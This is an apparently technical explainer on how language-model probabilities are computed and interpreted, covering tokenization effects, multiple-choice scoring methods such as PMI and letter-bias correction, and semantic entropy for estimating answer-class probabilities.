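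The same problem can arise at the end of an answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that after " natural language", a small Llama model gave " processing" a probability of 0.788 and the unfinished " processin" only 0.0000135. A string can't be less probable than a longer one that begins with it. The low number is the probability of just one token sequence, and it leaves out the case where the model produces " processing" as a single token.

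In English, a prompt that ends with a complete word and no space is usually safe. Chat applications also avoid the problem because a special token separates the user's message from the response. But Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. They asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the copy, which ended after a complete word but in the middle of a token. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15% of the Chinese cases, compared with 94% when the prompt ended at a token boundary. For German, the figures were 16% and 89%. Larger models did no better and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

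### From tokens to characters

A common remedy, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose a new one that starts with the deleted characters. This fixes the proverb, because " one" starts with a space. It fails for "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Deleting "l" still leaves the fragment " wor", and the most probable token that starts with "l" is "l" itself.

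Vieira and colleagues solve the problem by converting the token model into a character model. They consider every token sequence that covers the prompt, meaning that it spells out the prompt and that only its last token may run past the end. "Hello" + "," + " world" covers "Hello, worl", for example. Adding up the probabilities of all the covering sequences gives the probability that a text begins with those characters. The probability of the next character is then a ratio:

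$$P(\text{d} \mid \text{Hello, worl}) = \frac{P(\text{text begins "Hello, world"})}{P(\text{text begins "Hello, worl"})}$$

As many as 36,608 token sequences cover "Hello, worl", but the one that ends in " world" has about 98% of the total probability. The method can therefore keep only the most probable sequences at each step and lose little accuracy.

Phan and colleagues save work differently, by ignoring every sequence that the tokenizer could never produce. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, do the same for byte-pair encoding. Later text can change only the last few tokens of a prompt, so their method considers alternative tokenizations only for those. On 100-character samples that the tokenizer turned into about 23.5 tokens, it processed an average of 0.72 extra tokens.

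Their test shows how much the boundary matters. They cut English texts at random points, mostly mid-word, and had a small model predict the next character. The ordinary method scored 6.94 bits per character (lower is better), while the conversion scored 0.87, close to the original model's 0.85 when predicting whole tokens. In Xu and colleagues' copying task, the same conversion raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100% in Chinese, German and code.

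These exact methods give slightly different string probabilities because Vieira and colleagues include non-canonical token sequences and the other two groups exclude them. Hayase and colleagues expect the difference to be insignificant in practice.

### Splitting the question differently

The sum over tokenizations varies the answer's tokens but keeps the question's tokens fixed, so it doesn't show whether the answer would change if the same question were tokenized differently. A model might almost never generate unusual token sequences and still respond sensibly when given them.

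Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that many models keep most of their usual performance when English text is split into unusual tokens. They tested three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the questions either at random or into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Some unusual splits improved performance. The Llama tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

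Base models did much worse, producing garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", though they still seem to recognize the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to repeat a word with any typos corrected, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained version 92.0%. But neither did much better than chance at telling an unusual split from a real spelling mistake. A base model continues text in the style of its prompt, so a prompt that resembles misspelled writing leads to more misspelled writing. Post-training teaches the model to respond fluently whatever the style of the question.

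The English results do not hold equally for other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three post-trained models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell by 23.8%, Qwen3-8B's by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered their scores by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the unusual split had almost exactly as many tokens as the canonical one, so longer inputs don't explain most of it.

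Larger Qwen models lost somewhat less accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B further on English questions, each in 30 different tokenizations. Its accuracy across all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical input and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. The training did not make the model less sensitive to random splits, though they present it as a remedy. The relative loss was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after.

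Both studies measured whether answers were correct, not how probable they were. A model can give the same answer to two tokenizations of a question while the probability of that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable probability. In ordinary use the tokenizer always splits a question the same way, so users don't see the probability change with the split.

### What the sum leaves out

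Adding up token sequences corrects the probability of a string, such as the 0.06 for "Fincher" in the *Fight Club* table. It does not add in the probability of "David Fincher", which is a different string and could be combined with "Fincher" only on the basis of meaning. It also does not separate two meanings of one string. Cao and Rimell point out that a tokenizer can split "unionizable" after "un" or after "union". The first split suggests a substance that cannot form ions and the second a workforce that can form a union, but the sum combines them into one probability.

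## Synonyms and answer options in multiple-choice scoring

Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Fincher" and "David Fincher", split its probability between them. This can change which option scores highest in a multiple-choice test, because each option is listed in only one wording. A common way to test a base model is to give it the question without the options, compute the string probability of each option as a continuation, and count the most probable option as the model's answer. This method puts an option at a disadvantage if it has common synonyms that aren't on the list.

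*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. One example is the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". People easily choose the whirlpool bath, but a model that has not seen the options will favour "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which leaves little probability for a rare phrase like "Whirlpool bath". Suppose it gives "Bathtub" 0.30, "A bathtub" 0.15, "Puddle" 0.006 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.004. Scoring the options by probability then selects "Puddle", even though the model gives a total probability of at least 0.454 to answers that name some kind of bath.

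In another example, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". If the three probabilities were 0.25, 0.05 and 0.0005, rescaling each pair of options to sum to 1 would give the United States 0.83 when the options are "USA" and "Canada", but 0.01 when they are "U.S. of A." and "Canada". Both names for the United States express the same proposition here, so at least one of these numbers can't be the model's credence in it.

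### Dividing by a baseline

Holtzman and colleagues wanted to cancel out how common each wording is. They started from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable an answer $y$ becomes after a question $x$:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the answer with no context, and the models' estimates of it varied wildly. The solution was to measure the baseline after a short prompt $d$ that sets up the right kind of text, such as "? the answer is:" for a quiz or "because" for a cause. The resulting score is called domain conditional PMI. Without the logarithm, which doesn't affect the ranking, it is:

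$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}$$

With invented baselines, the bath question comes out like this:

| Option | After the question | After the domain prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 400 |
| Cup | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Coffee cup | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 |

"Whirlpool bath" now wins easily. To see why, split the probability of the string into the probability of the concept $c$ and the share of that probability that goes to this wording. If the wording has the same share after both prompts, it cancels:

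$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)} = \frac{P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c)}{P(c \mid d)\,P(y \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c \mid d)}$$

The score then measures how far the question raises the concept's probability above its baseline, which can differ greatly from how probable the concept is. If a question raises one answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 and another's from 0.2 to 0.6, their scores are 50 and 3. The method picks the first, although the second is twelve times as probable.

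Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that PMI scoring replaces competition between wordings with a related problem, competition between questions. By Bayes' theorem, ranking options by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the question. An answer that fits many questions has to divide its probability among them, so it gets a low score.

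### Results on GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared several scoring methods on 16 tests. With the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), dividing by the baseline beat raw probability on 12 tests, tied on one and lost on three. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the tests. The third column uses the average log probability per token, a common way to avoid penalizing long options.

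| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

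The losses are consistent with what the ratio measures. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases from science lessons, such as the one about ocean water that evaporates and condenses. These phrases are probable even without the question, and dividing by that probability removes their advantage. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, and many are odd even out of context. Odd endings tend to have a low probability of their own, which helps mark them as wrong, so dividing by it lowers accuracy.

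Averaging log probability per token, or length normalization, may work partly because it approximates dividing by the option's baseline probability. Byte-pair encoding tends to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so an option's baseline log probability depends roughly on its number of tokens. But the average isn't a probability of the option either. A string of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.35 but an average score corresponding to 0.9, and any number of different strings could have that score at once.

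Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies a similar idea to tests with a fixed set of labels. The tester replaces the input with a content-free one, such as "N/A", and then adjusts the label probabilities so that all labels are equally probable for that input. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when there is no review. If a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4, dividing by the baselines and rescaling gives 0.39 and 0.61, which changes the verdict to negative. These results do sum to 1, but the adjustment builds in the assumption that both labels are equally likely before anyone reads the review. On the five tests where Holtzman and colleagues could compare the methods using the largest GPT-3, domain conditional PMI did better on four and contextual calibration on one.

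### Removing the competition

Dividing by a baseline changes more than the competition between synonyms, so better accuracy doesn't show that this competition was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues therefore used COPA to build a test without it. An original item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, the options come first, as "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so". Each option is scored by the probability that "the bar closed" follows it, so the scored string is the same for both.

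In the original format, replacing "it was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to about −20, making the answer roughly 55 times less probable even though its meaning barely changed. In the flipped format, the log probability stayed at about −12, so flipping removed the effect of wording in this example.

The accuracy results are less clear. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason raw probability scored poorly. If so, flipping should have raised its accuracy to about the level of the corrected score. Flipping raised accuracy for four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the corrected score reached 89.2% on the original items. The flipped sentences sound less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but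 the experiment doesn't show how much of the corrected score's improvement came from reducing competition.

### How much competition can matter

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the competition itself. For each option $\ell$ on the list $L$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings that mean the same, including $\ell$. The competition is the probability that goes to the unlisted synonyms:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

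Nobody can list every synonym, but the total probability of the listed options is easy to compute. The competition can't be larger than what is left over. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the leftover is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, competition cannot change the choice if the probability off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options:

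$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\ell_1 \mid x) - P(\ell_2 \mid x)$$

The same arithmetic gives a range for the probability of each answer. The whirlpool bath and its synonyms together have a probability between 0.55 and 0.65. In the example with "U.S. of A." and "Canada", nearly 0.95 of the probability is on strings outside the list, so the range for the United States runs from 0.0005 to 0.95 and is almost useless.

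Listing the answer options in the prompt makes a model assign them more probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. When the prompt listed the options and gave two worked examples, competition between synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions.

Accuracy didn't always improve when models put more probability on the answer options. For Curie, a smaller GPT-3 base model, accuracy on MMLU tended to fall as that probability rose (correlation −0.84). For Google's FLAN-T5, which was trained on instructions, accuracy rose with it (correlation 1.00).

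Listing the answer options in the prompt shows a model which strings are acceptable without showing which one is right. If one option's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.4 and its rival's from 0.001 to 0.2, their total probability grows two hundredfold, but the first option still ranks higher. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the effect on total probability from the effect on accuracy by showing models the MMLU options without the question. The options' total probability rose from about zero to 67% on average, but accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 30.1%, where chance is 25%. Adding the question raised accuracy by a further 11.9 points and total probability by only 3.0 points. Base models may also do worse with a list because the prompt looks less like ordinary text.

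Domain conditional PMI helped when the prompt did not include the answer options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend it only for base models. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend showing the options labeled with letters and comparing the probabilities of the letters.

### Scoring letters instead of text

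In the letter format, the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and each option's score is the probability of its letter as the next token. A letter has no synonyms, and in Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests the letters together received nearly all the probability when the prompt included one worked example. But an option's score can depend on which letter it is given.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that 20 models preferred particular option letters. Llama-30B, an early Meta model, answered 53.1% of MMLU questions correctly in the original order. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 60.9% when the correct answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

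A model might be biased toward the letter A or toward whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters so that, for example, B could label the first option. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5's accuracy across letters only fell from 5.5 to 5.1 points. Removing the letters and having the model write out the option reduced it to 1.0. Most of GPT-3.5's bias came from the letters, though position still mattered for some other models. Removing the letters isn't a good general remedy, because for open models it means going back to scoring the options' text, which usually lowered accuracy.

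Their own correction, PriDe, treats the observed probability as a product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{option})$$

Suppose a model's preference between the option letters is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and its belief is 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney. With Canberra at A, the products are 0.42 and 0.12, which rescale to a probability of 0.78 for Canberra. With Canberra at B, the products are 0.28 and 0.18, and the probability is 0.61. PriDe estimates the letter preference by rotating the options on about 5% of the questions, then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by that estimate. With Canberra at A, dividing 0.78 by 0.6 and 0.22 by 0.4, then rescaling, recovers the 0.7.

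Zheng and colleagues describe the corrected number as the model's "true belief about the option content", which comes close to calling it a credence. This interpretation depends on the assumptions that the order of the options affects only the model's preference for letters and that this preference is the same whatever the options contain. If both assumptions held exactly and PriDe estimated the preference well, the corrected answer would be the same in every order.

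Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked 41 open models the questions from 12 benchmarks, once for every rotation of the answer options, and counted how often the chosen option changed, which they call the flip rate. For example, Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini answered A every time to a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. That was correct only when "heat" was at A. In the other three orders, the model gave "heat" a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and gave the rest to the wrong option at A. Averaging over the four orders would still put "heat" first, because each wrong option was at A in only one order.

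On tests with at least three options, PriDe reduced the effect of the correct answer's letter on accuracy from 16.7 percentage points to 9.6. It left the flip rate almost unchanged, so many answers still depended on the order of the options. In those cases, the corrected probability can't be a stable belief about the content. Flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities.

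Another method is to ask each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then multiply each option's two probabilities. This removed about a third of the flips and reduced the effect of the letter to 8.2 points. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

Order also matters less for some newer models. Ok and colleagues gave three closed OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions and measured how often their answers changed when the same prompt was repeated and when it was reordered. In all three, most of the disagreement would have occurred without reordering. The rates for repetition and reordering were 1.7% and 1.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Only GPT-6 Luna's answers changed clearly more often after reordering, at 16.8% and 21.0%.

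Long lists of options may still be a problem. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 20 options per question. Dividing out label preferences and averaging over all rotations lowered the flip rate from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18, but required 20 runs per question.

### First tokens and written answers

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters at the first token of the reply assumes that the reply starts with one of those letters. A chat model may start with "Sure" or refuse to answer. If the four letters together have a probability of only 0.02, their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 describe only the 2% of replies that start with one of them.

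*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter most probable as the first token with the answer in the full text for six post-trained models. On MMLU, the two disagreed for 51.4% of questions with Llama2-7b-Chat and 9.0% with Mixtral, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Llama's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by first token and 41.0% when scored by written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger difference for Gemma-7b, with 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer.

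The prompt can also push the first token towards a letter unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat opinion questions with a template that ended in "Answer: C". The most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. For five of the six models, they were also more consistent than the first tokens when the options were reordered.

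A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before answering, and by the time it writes its letter, the reasoning has usually settled the choice. If 60% of its chains lead to B and 40% to C, the final letter might have a probability of 0.99 in every run. That 0.99 measures only how firmly one chain of thought determines the letter. The probability that the model answers B is about 0.6, and estimating it requires many complete runs.

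### What the list of options adds

Even a rational reader would change their credences on seeing a list of options. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.80 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, 0.04 for Lynch, 0.01 for Tarantino and 0.15 for somebody else. If a test lists only these three names and guarantees that one is right, the credences should become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Multiplying these by 0.85, the original credence that the director is on the list, gives back the original numbers, but an ordinary multiple-choice test doesn't measure that credence.

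Options can also give away the answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Working out an answer and then picking the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Qwen3-32B scored 13 percentage points above chance when it saw the options without the question.

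The probability a model gives an answer letter can reflect clues in the options as well as knowledge of the subject. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy was a better guide to performance on open questions if the model reasoned before it saw the options. Adding more options didn't reliably solve the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and the original MMLU has four, yet reasoning models extracted more from MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models did from MMLU's. Models score 16% to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro, but *Rigel-Ladon* notes that its questions are also harder, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

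A "none of the above" option could in principle measure a model's credence that the right answer is missing. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in an answer and the tester replaces that answer with "none of the above", the new option should get a probability of about 0.9. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made this change to MMLU questions and found that the accuracy of 28 models fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Replacing a wrong option instead had little effect, and *LANTERN* (2026) found that it slightly helped most models on most of its benchmarks.

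The letter probabilities barely reflected these errors. When "none of the above" became the right answer, GPT-4o mini answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, but the probability of its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average. One possible explanation, from *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), is that models compare the options with one another without checking whether any is good enough. A high letter probability would then mean that an option is better than its rivals, and the model could still have a low credence that it is true.

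The wording of the extra option can also affect how often a model chooses it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. The model chose the last option 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 16.7% of the time when it was worded "Something else".

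Newer models still have trouble with "none of the above" as an answer option. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to rewrite questions so that this option became correct, and then to answer their own versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. The samples were small, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21, and a model could also fail by rewriting the question badly.

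Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more often without making it better at judging when to do so. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong.

### Which scores could be credences

Multiplying a domain conditional PMI ratio by the concept's baseline probability would turn it into a probability. In the bath example, a ratio of 400 and a baseline of 0.00115 for all kinds of bath give 0.46. But finding that baseline means adding up the probabilities of all the wordings, which the method was meant to avoid. Length-normalized scores have no such conversion. Rescaling them to sum to 1 makes them look like credences, but nothing in the method ties them to how often the model would give each answer.

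The raw probability of an option's text is close to the probability of the answer only when unlisted synonyms have very little probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues' bound can establish this for a particular question if the option has a single meaning. Even then, the result is the probability that the model gives the answer, which it might do for reasons other than believing it.

Among these scores, letter probabilities are the best candidates for credences, but only if the question has exactly one right option, the probabilities stay stable when the options are reordered, and the letters match the answers the model writes. A letter's probability could then be a credence that its option is right, given that one of the options is. It could be a credence in the proposition itself only if the options cover every possibility, as "before 1900" and "in 1900 or later" do for a date. For open questions,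 researchers can avoid listing options by sampling free answers and counting together those with the same meaning, or by asking the model whether a single statement is true.

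## Adding up probability over answers that mean the same

Nobody can list in advance every wording of every answer to an open question, so Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to the same question from the model. They grouped the answers with the same meaning and added up the probability in each group. To flag unreliable answers, they then reduced the group probabilities to a single number, semantic entropy. The group probabilities are closer to credences than the entropy is.

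### Computing semantic entropy

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The method has three steps:

1. Sample answers from the model. Many experiments use ten.
2. Sort the answers into meaning classes. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Add up the string probabilities in each class, and take the entropy of the totals.

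For a question $x$ and a meaning class $c$, the class probability and the semantic entropy are:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Before grouping, the entropy of the three strings is:

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

"Paris" and "It's Paris" form one class with a probability of 0.9, and "London" forms another with 0.1. The semantic entropy is therefore much lower:

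$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge, and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

Kuhn and colleagues used a small separate model to decide entailment. Its input is the question with one answer, followed by the question with the other, and it labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The question is needed because the word "Paris" alone makes no claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". The software puts the first answer in its own class, then compares each later answer with one member of each existing class and starts a new class if none match.

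### Entropy is not a credence

Semantic entropy measures only how spread out the probability is across meanings, so it would still be 0.33 if "London" had 0.9 and the Paris answers shared 0.1. The class probability, here 0.9 for the proposition that Paris is the capital, is the candidate for a credence.

Entropy and class probability can rank two questions in opposite orders. Suppose one question has a leading answer with a class probability of 0.8 and three rivals with about 0.067 each, while another has two answers with 0.5 each. The first question has higher entropy (0.72 versus 0.69), even though its leading answer is more probable than either answer to the second.

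A wide spread also doesn't show that a model lacks settled credences. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that no stable "semantic belief" lies behind them. But if a model had a stable credence of 0.5 in each of two incompatible answers and sampled in proportion to its credences, half of all pairs of samples would contradict each other.

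### Estimating a class probability

The sum in the definition runs over every string in the class, including wordings that no sample will ever contain. Kuhn and colleagues call the full sum intractable for free text. Researchers estimate it from a sample, and different estimators can give considerably different results.

Take the *Fight Club* example again, in which the five listed wordings of "Fincher directed it" have a total probability of 0.85. Suppose ten samples contain "David Fincher" six times, "Fight Club was directed by David Fincher." twice, "The director was David Fincher." once and "David Lynch" once. The string probabilities are 0.46, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04. The same ten samples give these results:

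| Method | Fincher | Lynch |
|---|---|---|
| Count the samples | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Count, leaving room for unseen answers | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Count, starting from a prior | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Add the distinct strings | at least 0.74 | at least 0.04 |
| Add the distinct strings, then rescale | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Add one string probability per sample, then rescale | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Add length-normalized scores, then rescale | 0.87 | 0.13 |

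Counting samples needs no access to token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. The share of samples in a class converges on the class probability as the number of samples grows, but ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a class has a probability of 0.9, all ten samples fall into it 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1.

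Counting also gives no probability to meanings that did not come up. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) both identify this as a source of bias in small samples. *SENECA* (2026) describes a standard remedy, the Good–Turing estimate, which sets the total probability of unseen meanings to the number of meanings seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. In the example, only Lynch came up once, so unseen answers get 1/10 and the estimates for the answers that did come up shrink by a tenth. When all ten samples agree, no meaning is seen exactly once, so the estimate for unseen meanings is still zero.

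Adding the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled from a class gives a lower bound on the probability of that class. The Fincher class has at least 0.46 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.74, because the unsampled wordings can only add to it. It has at most 0.96, because "David Lynch" alone has 0.04. This works like Wiegreffe and colleagues' bound for multiple-choice options, except that the model generated the strings.

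Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, combine these lower bounds with the counts. They start from a prior that treats all $K$ possible classes alike. After $N$ samples, of which $n_j$ fall in class $j$, the expected class probability is:

$$\frac{n_j + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, Fincher gets an estimated probability of 9.5/11.5, or 0.83. Ciosek and colleagues exclude every distribution that gives a class less probability than its lower bound. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so they use a separate set of questions to estimate how it varies.

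Rescaling turns the lower bounds into numbers that sum to 1, but it assumes that the probability of the unsampled strings divides between the classes in the same proportions as that of the sampled ones. The sampled strings in the example have a total probability of 0.78, so rescaling raises 0.74 to 0.74/0.78, or 0.95. If every sample had been "David Fincher", rescaling would have raised 0.46 to 1.

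A further error arises if the sum counts a string again each time it comes up. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write the sum over samples rather than over distinct strings, and so do Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. A common string then counts double, because it comes up more often and also has a higher probability each time. More samples don't help. In the Paris example, this version converges on the following value instead of 0.9:

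$$\frac{0.5^2 + 0.4^2}{0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.98$$

Length normalization averages log probability per token, which amounts to replacing the probability of a string of $n$ tokens with its $n$th root. "David Fincher" has three tokens, including the end marker, so its score is the cube root of 0.46, or 0.77. The nine-token "Fight Club was directed by David Fincher." scores 0.84, although its probability is less than half that of the shorter string. The scores of the three Fincher strings add up to 2.3, which cannot be a probability. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rescale the scores to sum to 1. But Lynch's share then rises from 0.04 to 0.13, only because taking roots raises small numbers proportionally more than large ones.

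Estimating the model's own distribution requires sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. In the Paris example, the first tokens of the two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.9, so top-p sampling would remove "London" and raise the probability of the Paris class to 1. Kuhn and colleagues got their best error detection at a temperature of 0.5, but that setting would raise the Paris class from 0.9 to about 0.98.

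### Detecting wrong answers

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two right answers have entropies of 0.1 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0.3 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

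AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC cannot show that a class probability of 0.9 is close to correct.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with up to 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a given passage. The largest model's ten sampled answers to a trivia question had 1.89 different meanings on average when it answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions, so the number of meanings, rather than their probabilities, provided much of the information.

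Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using chat models such as Llama 2. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true. Grouping by meaning helped to find errors in the models of that time.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, because the answers then all fall into one class. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets only "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Missing consistent errors is not a defect in a measure of credence, because a model with high credence in a falsehood should have a high probability for the class of answers that express it.

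A change that improves detection does not necessarily improve the estimate of a class probability. Ciosek and colleagues compared rescaled estimates with and without length normalization on 12 combinations of models and datasets. Length normalization raised the AUROC in 11 of them with five samples per question, but lowered it in ten with two samples. Most of the differences were small, and neither result justifies treating length-normalized scores as probabilities.

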